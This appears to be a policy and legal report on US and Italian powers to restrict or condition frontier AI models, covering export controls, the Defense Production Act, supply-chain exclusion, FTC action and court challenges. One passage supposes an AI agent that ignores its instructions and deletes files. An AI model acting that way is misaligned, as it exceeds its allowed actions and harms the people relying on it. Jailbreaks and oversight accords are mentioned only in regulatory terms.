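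Letting developers choose who gets access first would not make the choice neutral. Anthropic's Glasswing partners include Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and a supplier to it. It also makes sense to favour large organisations at first, because one repair by a major software maker protects everyone who uses the product. Publishing the names of the organisations with access would help attackers work out whose accounts to steal.

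The government could publish its criteria without naming the organisations it chooses. It could also let organisations apply, give reasons to those it rejects, and set a date when the preference ends. A coalition of advocates pressed for openness about the wider review in a letter to Trump on 9 September. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), called for the administration to publish its framework and objected to a confidential process for giving the government priority access.

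Developers have a similar complaint about unequal treatment, since Anthropic's commitments apply only to Anthropic. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a holding category of the export rules, so that every developer could see the threshold.

### What happens when a company breaks a condition

A term in an export licence is the firmest condition the Commerce Department could have set. A company that breaks one violates the export rules and risks the same penalties as a company that exports without a licence. Anthropic was under a similar condition between 26 and 30 June. It could give Mythos 5 to the organisations in the annex, but supplying an unlisted foreign customer would have been a violation.

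The letter of 30 June removed the licence requirement and the penalties that came with it. If Anthropic now breaks one of its three commitments, it doesn't violate an export rule. Lutnick can respond by restoring the controls, a right he reserved "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted by Spencer Fane. If Anthropic reported a jailbreak ten days late, the department couldn't impose a fine under the letter, so it would have to either overlook the delay or restrict the model again.

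The wording also lets the department restore the controls because circumstances have changed, even if Anthropic has kept every promise. Spencer Fane found no criteria in the letter for restoring them, and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm also notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

Either side could enforce a contract in court. An agency buying access to a model could specify safeguards and end the deal or claim damages if the company failed to provide them. But the contract would ordinarily cover only the service the agency was buying, so the company could still sell a version with weaker safeguards to everyone else. The testing agreements of 2024 were not binding, and no published account describes the June commitments as a contract.

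A public promise can become enforceable through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. If Anthropic advertised that its filter blocked a jailbreak 99 percent of the time but knew the real figure was 60 percent, the FTC would have a plausible case. The FTC's first action against a company usually ends in an order, and the company faces fines if it violates that order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy claims in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

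The FTC can punish a company for a false claim about a safeguard, but deception law doesn't require the company to have the safeguard or to keep promising it. A private assurance to Lutnick that customers never saw would be a poor basis for a deception case. The agency is nonetheless investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

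### The White House accord of September 2026

Six companies made commitments with even weaker backing on 29 September, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator is to assess it independently. An independent board committee is to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

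Baker Botts found no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so a company can choose its own auditor. None of the four layers requires a company to hold back a model while a problem remains. If an auditor reported in March that a company's monitoring had failed, the company could still release its next model in April without breaching the accord, as long as it was working on a repair.

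The administration later added deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. These deadlines make the promises much easier to check, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor, while it is hard to prove that its controls are not "robust". The White House announced no penalty for missing a deadline. The FTC might have a case if a company falsely told its customers that it had hired an auditor.

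The accord has one advantage over the June bargain, which is that six companies made the same commitments, including Meta, which had not signed a testing agreement with CAISI. The text also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Critics doubt that self-policing will be enough in the meantime. Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. In the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), she says that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

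### The example of foreign investment review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Companies often enter this review voluntarily, but they can't safely ignore it. The committee gets its powers from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. Those powers don't extend to an American company's release of its own model, but they are an example of what Congress can attach to a voluntary filing.

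| | CFIUS | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| How a case starts | Usually a voluntary filing; some sensitive deals must file, and the committee can call in others | Amazon's report, after launch |
| Time limit | 45 days for review, usually up to 45 more for investigation, then 15 for the president | None for the negotiation |
| Standard for conditions | They must resolve the risk, and officials must be able to verify and monitor compliance | "Appropriate safeguards", as Lutnick judged them |
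| Penalty for a breach | Up to $5 million per violation, or more for a large deal | Possible return of the controls |
| Reopening a settled case | False or missing information, or a material breach | A breach, or changed circumstances |
| Power to block | The president, under the statute | The Commerce Secretary, on a disputed reading of export law |

Companies file voluntarily because clearance protects them. If they complete a deal without it, the committee can investigate years later and the president can order the buyer to sell. A company that accepts conditions and keeps them can generally rely on its clearance, but Anthropic received no comparable protection on 30 June.

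The penalties also let officials respond to a breach without undoing the deal. In 2024 CFIUS announced that T-Mobile had paid $60 million for violating an agreement it made during its merger with Sprint. The company had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had not reported some incidents promptly. A late report by Anthropic would be a similar failure, but the 30 June letter provides for no comparable fine.

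Politics can affect negotiations over conditions even when a statute governs them. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June after the companies accepted a national security agreement. The agreement included a "golden share" that lets the government veto certain company decisions. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, also keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can seldom judge whether a condition fits the risk.

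Software is hard to inspect even when the government has legal power. TikTok's Chinese owner spent years negotiating with CFIUS over safeguards for American users' data. Officials eventually rejected its proposal, partly because they doubted they could monitor compliance across so much code and so many data flows. An AI law modelled on CFIUS would face the same difficulty with classifiers that a developer can retrain every week, and the government would need far more testers than CAISI has.

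## Other legal powers over a model or its maker

Executive Order 14409 left other powers in place besides export controls. Officials could use a Korean War law on industrial production, emergency powers over foreign commerce, government purchasing rules, or consumer protection law. Congress wrote none of these with dangerous AI models in mind. The government has used some of them on AI companies, but there is no public case of it using one to stop a frontier model because of what testers found.

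### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to direct factory production towards the Korean War. The president can use the act's main powers when he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, and presidents have delegated most of the decisions to departments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise federal contracts. Section 705, part of the general provisions in Title VII, lets the president demand information.

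President Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act on AI developers. In October 2023, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to make companies training "dual-use foundation models" report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found, among other things. The order defined such models partly by their performance at dangerous tasks, such as automated hacking, and included models with safeguards added by the developer. The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the Act to compel these reports. The Commerce Department later proposed a rule for quarterly reporting, but had not finished it when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

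An official could use section 705 again if a developer declined voluntary review. The company would have to hand over its own test results but could still launch on the planned day. Section 705 also allows the government to inspect "property", and an official might argue that this includes running tests on an unreleased model, though that reading is untested. The penalty for wilful refusal is a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and only the prison term would worry the executives of a large AI company.

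Under Title I, the government can place a priority order by attaching a rating to a purchase. A company that normally supplies the product must accept the order and fill it ahead of conflicting ones, and it usually has 10 or 15 working days to reply. Such an order would secure the government's access to a model but would not require the developer to withhold the model from anyone else. If the order took up 30 percent of the computing power set aside for a launch, fewer customers would get the model at first, but the order would not change the model or fix its flaws.

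Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which is closer to a power to block a release. An official might claim that this lets the government reserve a new model for defence users. But to control general distribution in the civilian market, the president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without serious disruption. A hosted model is scarce only in that running it takes chips. H.R. 7688, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would limit such control to one year, with an extension of up to 180 days. No president is known to have tried to withhold an AI model this way.

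In February 2026, Pentagon officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the limits it had set on military use, but they didn't carry out the threat. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that Claude without those limits was a product it had never sold.

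Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, and Congress later extended them to 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), dated 2 August, moves the expiry to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the resulting stopgap law on 2 September, and it funds federal agencies until the same December date, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. If the signed law kept the Senate's wording, the Act's main powers will lapse on 11 December unless Congress extends them again.

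During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The law firm thinks agencies can arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already carry a rating. An official with a finding in mid-December would have to check whether the act was still in force before relying on it.

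The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists the few sections of the Act that never expire. One is section 708, which lets companies make voluntary agreements to support national defence and gives those that carry out an approved agreement a defence against antitrust claims. Trump invoked this section in June 2026 to bring arms manufacturers together over munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. AI developers could in principle use it to agree to hold back similar models, so that no company lost customers by waiting alone. That use is untested too, and the government could not make anyone join.

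### Emergency economic powers

Most American sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. To use it, the president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. He can do both on the same day, without a hearing, and the Treasury or Commerce Department usually works out the details.

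Presidents have kept a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in force since 2015. Trump might cite it to forbid a developer to sell access to a new model abroad. That would avoid the dispute over whether using a hosted model is an export. But like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, it would not cover domestic use, because an American who uses an American model at home is not dealing in foreign property. An official might argue that the developer's foreign shareholders give them a property interest that brings domestic use under the emergency power. That argument is untested, and if it worked, the president could control almost any large American company by citing a foreign threat.

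Congress also exempted "information or informational materials" in any format, so the president can't use the Act to regulate or prohibit their import or export, even indirectly. The text lists publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs as examples. In 2020 the first Trump administration relied on the Act to restrict TikTok. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, partly because the videos users shared were informational materials.

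A developer would argue that a chatbot's answers are also information. The government could reply that the exemption leaves out some exports that other laws already control. It could also reply that the Treasury has long excluded material that doesn't yet exist when the parties make their deal, such as a commissioned book. A hosted model writes its answer only after the customer asks, so the Treasury might treat the answer as a made-to-order service. Open weights are complete before anyone downloads them, so their developers have a better claim to the exemption. No court is known to have applied either argument to an AI model.

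In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president's power to "regulate" imports under the Act does not include imposing tariffs, as Trump had done. A ban on foreign sales of a model is easier to defend, because the Act expressly allows the president to prohibit transactions. The Act also mentions licences, so the Treasury could ban foreign sales and then license a developer that had repaired its safeguards. But a company could cite the ruling against an official who claimed a large power that the Act does not mention, such as the power to require permits for releases to Americans.

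The government has come closest to using the Act on frontier AI with a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. The rule would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report foreign training runs that could produce a model useful for cyberattacks. The department had not finalized it when Biden left office. No president is known to have used the Act to halt an American developer's release.

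### Rules on foreign technology

A 2019 executive order based on the same emergency law lets the Commerce Secretary block deals in information technology from "foreign adversaries", including China and Russia, or allow them with conditions. The Secretary must first find that technology designed, made or supplied by a person under an adversary's ownership, control or jurisdiction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. The department normally gives the parties 30 days to respond to a proposed decision.

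In June 2024 the department used these rules to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling software to Americans. Kaspersky had to stop sending updates to its existing American customers on 29 September, which gave them about three months to find a replacement. The department could similarly forbid American companies to host DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi, or to sell products built on them, but it is not known to have done so.

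This is the only power in this section that Congress or the president aimed at technology coming into the country, and it would not apply to a model that an American company built without foreign involvement. The government could use it to keep a Chinese open-weight model out of American cloud services and app stores, which it cannot do by sending a letter to a US developer, but could not use it to remove copies from people's own machines. Because the rules depend on the emergency law, the exemption for informational materials also applies, so a ban on the weights themselves might fail in court.

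### Supply-chain exclusion

The government can refuse to buy a product and stop its contractors from using it in government work. Two statutes allow this because of a supply-chain risk. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to agencies across the government. Section 3252 of title 10 covers the Pentagon's national security systems. Under section 4713, the head of an agency decides, and the supplier normally gets notice and 30 days to respond. The agency can act first if it finds an urgent national security interest.

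Agencies usually give the "supply-chain risk" label to companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). In March 2026, the Pentagon gave it to Anthropic, an American company whose models were running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the Pentagon's networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted on having the model for "all lawful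 uses". Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

In late February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to drop those as well. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act and to label the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that Anthropic endangered it. On 27 February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain.

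Hegseth issued the formal determination under section 4713 on 3 March. He found a significant supply-chain risk that less intrusive measures could not reasonably address, and he cited urgency to make the exclusion immediate. The department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in the department's work. In its petition, Anthropic dates the notice to 4 March and mentions a separate notice under section 3252. The company challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and the section 3252 designation in a federal trial court in California.

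The California case ended first, on 27 August, when Judge Rita Lin struck down the section 3252 designation. That statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she ruled that it did not cover a supplier openly enforcing limits in good faith. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She concluded that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

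The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. Section 4713's broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Anthropic argued that the words around "manipulate" limited it to hostile conduct. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed, reasoning that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and that this training manipulates how the product works, whatever the company's intent. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

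The majority also accepted Hegseth's finding that nothing milder would work. Reviewing every system that used Claude would have been slow and costly, so he could choose to exclude Anthropic outright. The judges rejected the company's due process claim because the department had good reason to act quickly and hear objections later. They also found no retaliation for speech, because the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy on AI safety and excluded it only after the contract talks failed.

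Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "otherwise manipulate" in light of "sabotage" and "maliciously" to require deceptive or subversive conduct. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked. The National Law Review article supports her worry, noting that a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or push an update to its program, might also count as a supply-chain risk.

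Her reading fits the statute better, because nearly every software supplier can change how its product works. The majority is right that a commander needs to know whether a system will do its job, whatever the supplier's motives. But the Pentagon could have met that need by ending the contract and buying from another supplier. It had much less reason to stop a defence contractor from using Claude to check an engineering drawing, which involves neither surveillance nor autonomous weapons.

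The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The section 3252 designation is no longer in force, but the section 4713 designation is, and contractors still have to comply with it, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains.

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same panel or the full court. It argued that American companies would otherwise risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

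Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, although the other judges could use the argument in Henderson's dissent. The court had not publicly decided the request when he wrote.

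### A penalty that leaves the model unchanged

The designation did not stop Anthropic from releasing anything. The company launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, three months after Hegseth signed the designation. The Commerce Department's list of organisations approved for Mythos 5 included government agencies, even though the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products from its own systems. The D.C. Circuit ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government. The majority doubted that the exclusion had harmed Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's reported valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

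Contractors may still cut back their use of an excluded product more than the law requires. The standard clause forbids them to use it "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear whether that covers a payroll program that uses Claude. The National Law Review expects some companies to remove Anthropic's products completely to be safe. A developer with many customers in the defence industry could lose a lot of business, so officials could use the threat of designation to press for a delay. But a developer willing to accept the loss could still release the model to the public.

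The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because Claude refused too much, while the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 because a jailbreak could make it refuse too little. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the filter that ended the June shutdown also counts as manipulating how the model works, so fixing a safeguard for one department could give another a reason to exclude the developer. No agency has made this argument about a safety repair.

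Exclusion makes more sense when the danger is to the government's own systems. If testers found that an AI agent ignored its instructions and deleted files, the Pentagon could keep the agent off its networks while the company worked on a repair. If the model were open-weight, the Pentagon could ban contractors from using any copy in Pentagon work. Exclusion would not protect other users of the agent, such as hospitals.

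An agency can also set conditions when it buys a model. So far, officials have used this power mainly to seek fewer restrictions on their own use. Mondaq describes contract terms, still proposals in mid-2026, that would let agencies use any AI tool they buy however they like.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair business practices as well as false claims about a safeguard. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury. The commissioners decide whether to bring a case. They would need evidence of likely harm to consumers, and a national security finding is neither required nor sufficient.

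The FTC's usual process can involve an investigation of a year or more before any order. The agency can move faster by asking a federal judge for a temporary order when it has reason to believe that a company is violating the law "or is about to violate" it. The quoted words could in theory cover a planned launch. The FTC would have to persuade the judge that releasing a model with a known jailbreak was probably unfair and that stopping the release served the public interest. The agency is not known to have tried this with a frontier model.

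In two settlements over smaller AI products, the FTC made companies delete or stop using the technology after it said consumers had already been harmed. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo app company, agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had built from the photos of users it had allegedly misled. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for security because its system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

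Like most national security findings, the FTC's 2024 case against Rytr concerned harm that had not happened yet. Rytr's AI writing tool could produce detailed fake product reviews, but the agency didn't allege that anyone had posted one. It argued that supplying the tool was itself unfair, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the feature. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC cancelled the order, saying that the complaint had not met the legal standard and that the order burdened AI innovation.

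To bring a case against a developer whose model could help hackers, the FTC would need much the same argument it gave up in the Rytr case. The likely injury would be far more serious than a fake review, which would strengthen the FTC's case, but customers also benefit from a model that finds flaws before attackers do. The FTC can also demand documents and written answers from companies, and in 2023 it sent OpenAI a long list of questions. Such demands can reveal facts about a model without affecting its release.

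### Italy's actions against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority halted ChatGPT under a privacy law that does not address dangerous capabilities. The law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, requires a legal basis for using personal data and lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of it. On 30 March 2023 the Italian authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately. It cited a recent leak of users' data, the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and the absence of any age check.

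OpenAI could not run the service in Italy without processing its users' data, so it blocked access there. The authority then published the changes that would get the order lifted. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, let people object to training on their data, and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the shutdown. Like Anthropic in June 2026, OpenAI had to turn off a product for far more people than had complained about it, but it could read the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it.

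The authority moved even faster against DeepSeek, whose R1 model became popular in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

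DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, and the order did not affect copies that Italians ran on their own computers. Those copies sent no data to DeepSeek, so they didn't raise the problem the authority was trying to solve. If the worry had been that R1 could help someone attack a power company, the order would not have removed that danger. A privacy regulator would also have no obvious reason to stop a model that handled personal data lawfully but was very good at hacking.

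Italy could act alone against OpenAI in 2023 because the company had no European base. OpenAI has since set one up in Dublin, and the Irish data protection authority now normally leads cases about how the company handles data across the EU. Other national authorities can still take urgent temporary measures in their own countries.

### The powers compared

In the table, "untested" means no government is known to have used the power in that way on a frontier model. The last column covers weights a developer has already published, unless the entry mentions an earlier stage.

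| Power | Can block before release | Can require mitigation | Can stop a released model | Works on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Untested; foreign access only | Indirectly, as the price of lifting a restriction (Fable 5) | Foreign access only, on a disputed reading; Fable 5 went offline for everyone | No; a letter before publication is untested |
| Defense Production Act | Untested and doubtful, through allocation | Untested; it can compel safety reports | Untested and doubtful, through allocation | No; it can compel reports before publication |
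| Emergency economic powers | Untested; foreign transactions only | Untested, through licence conditions | Untested; foreign transactions only | Doubtful, because of the exemption for information |
| Foreign technology rules | Untested; adversary countries' technology only | Untested, through conditions on a deal | Untested on AI; used on Kaspersky's software | Partly, by banning US hosting and sales; untested |
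| Supply-chain exclusion | No | No, except as a condition of purchase | Only in government work (Anthropic) | Only in government work; untested |
| Federal Trade Commission | Untested; needs a court order | Untested on frontier models; used in settlements over smaller AI products | Untested on frontier models; used on facial recognition | No, beyond orders to the developer or a business using a copy |
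| Italian data protection law | Untested; only for unlawful use of personal data | Yes, for privacy problems (ChatGPT) | Yes, within Italy (ChatGPT); ordered against DeepSeek | Not against private copies (DeepSeek R1) |

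## Challenging a restriction in court and in Congress

Anthropic negotiated the return of Fable 5 in June 2026 and never sued over the export controls, although it was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in two courts. A company facing such controls can appeal within the Commerce Department, sue, or complain to Congress. Most of these remedies take longer than the 18 days the controls lasted.

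### Appealing to the department

Most developers would begin with the agency that restricted them. A company can apply for a licence, and the export rules also let anyone directly and adversely affected by most kinds of BIS decision appeal to the Under Secretary who runs the bureau. The company has 45 days to file, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it.

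To appeal in June, Anthropic would have had to ask Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler to overrule his boss, Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had signed the letter to the company.

### The review that Congress closed off

Companies that sue federal agencies usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The act requires agencies to give notice and take comments before they issue most rules, and it lets judges strike down decisions that are badly reasoned or lack evidence. Congress exempted export controls from nearly all of this. Under section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, what officials do under the Export Control Reform Act "shall not be subject to" the 1946 act's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. The exceptions mainly concern civil penalties.

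A judge therefore can't ask the usual questions about the June letter, such as whether CAISI had time to assess the jailbreak or whether a narrower measure would have worked. Anthropic also couldn't have had the decision set aside as unreasonable by arguing that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, which was its best factual argument. The department must offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, but Anthropic could have gotten that hearing only by continuing to serve foreign customers and risking prosecution.

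### Claims that officials exceeded the statute

Courts will still hear a claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, or beyond their legal powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said the challenger has to show that the agency went entirely outside its powers and broke a specific prohibition in the statute, not just that it misread the law.

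Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang, sued the Commerce Department after BIS put it on the Entity List in July 2020 over alleged forced labour. The list restricts exports to named foreign parties. According to Midpage's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021), a case digest, the company argued that the Act did not allow listings for human rights reasons. It also argued that BIS had broken its own regulation, which required "specific and articulable facts". The trial judge refused an injunction, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in July 2022. Judge Katsas (2022), who later wrote the ruling for the Pentagon against Anthropic, asked whether the department had crossed "clear and mandatory" limits, and the court found that it probably had not.

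FedEx lost a similar case in the same court that month. It had objected that the department was holding it liable for illegal exports in packages whose contents it didn't know. Judge Millett (2022) began the opinion by noting that the department had long regulated sensitive exports and that Congress confirmed its authority to do so in 2018.

These cases seem to weaken a developer's position in a dispute over hosted access. In an ordinary case, a judge would decide what "export" means and might well reject the government's reading. In an *ultra vires* case, the developer must point to a provision that clearly forbids that reading, and nothing in the Act expressly excludes remote use of a model. The Act also includes a catch-all power to take any action necessary to carry out the export control provisions, according to Midpage's digest of the Changji appeal.

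A procedural claim might do better. The section Lutnick cited allows interim controls on emerging technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period. The export statute imposes this requirement, so the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act does not remove it. If the government never ran the process for Anthropic's models, the company could argue that it skipped a step Congress required. The government would answer that Lutnick also cited the military-intelligence rule, which has no such step. Anthropic would then also have to challenge that rule's worldwide use.

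### The Legion LegalTech suit

The first challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It sued in the federal trial court in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after Lutnick's letter. According to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*, the order cut off Legion's software developers in Canada and disrupted its business. Anthropic took no part in the case and, when reporters asked about it, said it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

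Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Administrative Procedure Act claim had to overcome the exemption. Lutnick had not relied on the emergency powers law, so Legion was probably trying to prevent the government from falling back on it. The complaint also argued that the models and their answers were informational materials, which the emergency powers law protects, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes.

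Legion had a better claim to standing than many customers would. The government could argue that an American user lost access because Anthropic, not Lutnick, chose to switch the model off for everyone. It could not make that argument about developers in Canada, because the letter itself required a licence to serve them. Legion also had a contract for access to Fable 5.

The company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts while the case continues. In its complaint, it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The word "existential" matters legally because courts in Washington usually treat lost money as irreparable only if it threatens the survival of the business. A small software company can claim such a threat more easily than Anthropic could.

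Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, also wanted to prevent a precedent. He asked in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI or another developer. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and by 7 July Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No judge is known to have ruled on any of Legion's arguments.

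### When the government withdraws the order

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case about a restriction normally becomes moot once the restriction ends and a judge has nothing left to suspend. An *ultra vires* claim doesn't provide damages either, so Legion could not have continued a lawsuit to recover the money it lost in the shutdown.

Legion could have argued for one of two exceptions. Under the first, a defendant can't end a case just by stopping what it was doing if it remains free to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government took an American off the No Fly List and then argued that his lawsuit was over. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back on the list for the same reasons. Lutnick's letter of 30 June expressly kept the right to restore the controls, which would have helped Legion. The second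 exception covers disputes that end before a court can decide them and are likely to happen again to the same party. Eighteen days is short enough, but Legion would have needed evidence that another order was likely.

An agency can avoid an unfavourable precedent by rescinding an order once someone sues over it, because few plaintiffs want to pay lawyers to argue about an order that no longer affects them. The agency can then use the same legal theory again. In 2025, the District of Columbia sued over an order giving a federal official control of its police. The Attorney General rescinded the order the same day, and the District dropped its case six weeks later, according to Bloomberg Law's *DC Drops Suit Challenging Bondi Order in Takeover of Police* (2025).

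### Prior restraint and computer code

A challenger can still bring constitutional claims despite the exemption for export controls, because courts don't read a statute as barring such claims unless Congress clearly meant it to. Constitutional claims also make it easier to show irreparable harm, since the Supreme Court treats even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable.

A developer's main constitutional argument would be that the restriction was a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech before it happens. Courts have presumed such orders unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country before a court could block it, and courts have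 often used his test since.

The argument works only if a model, or what it produces, is speech. Courts first considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a licence. A trial judge ruled in 1996 that its source code was speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999 and struck down the licensing rules. But the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the opinion is not binding precedent.

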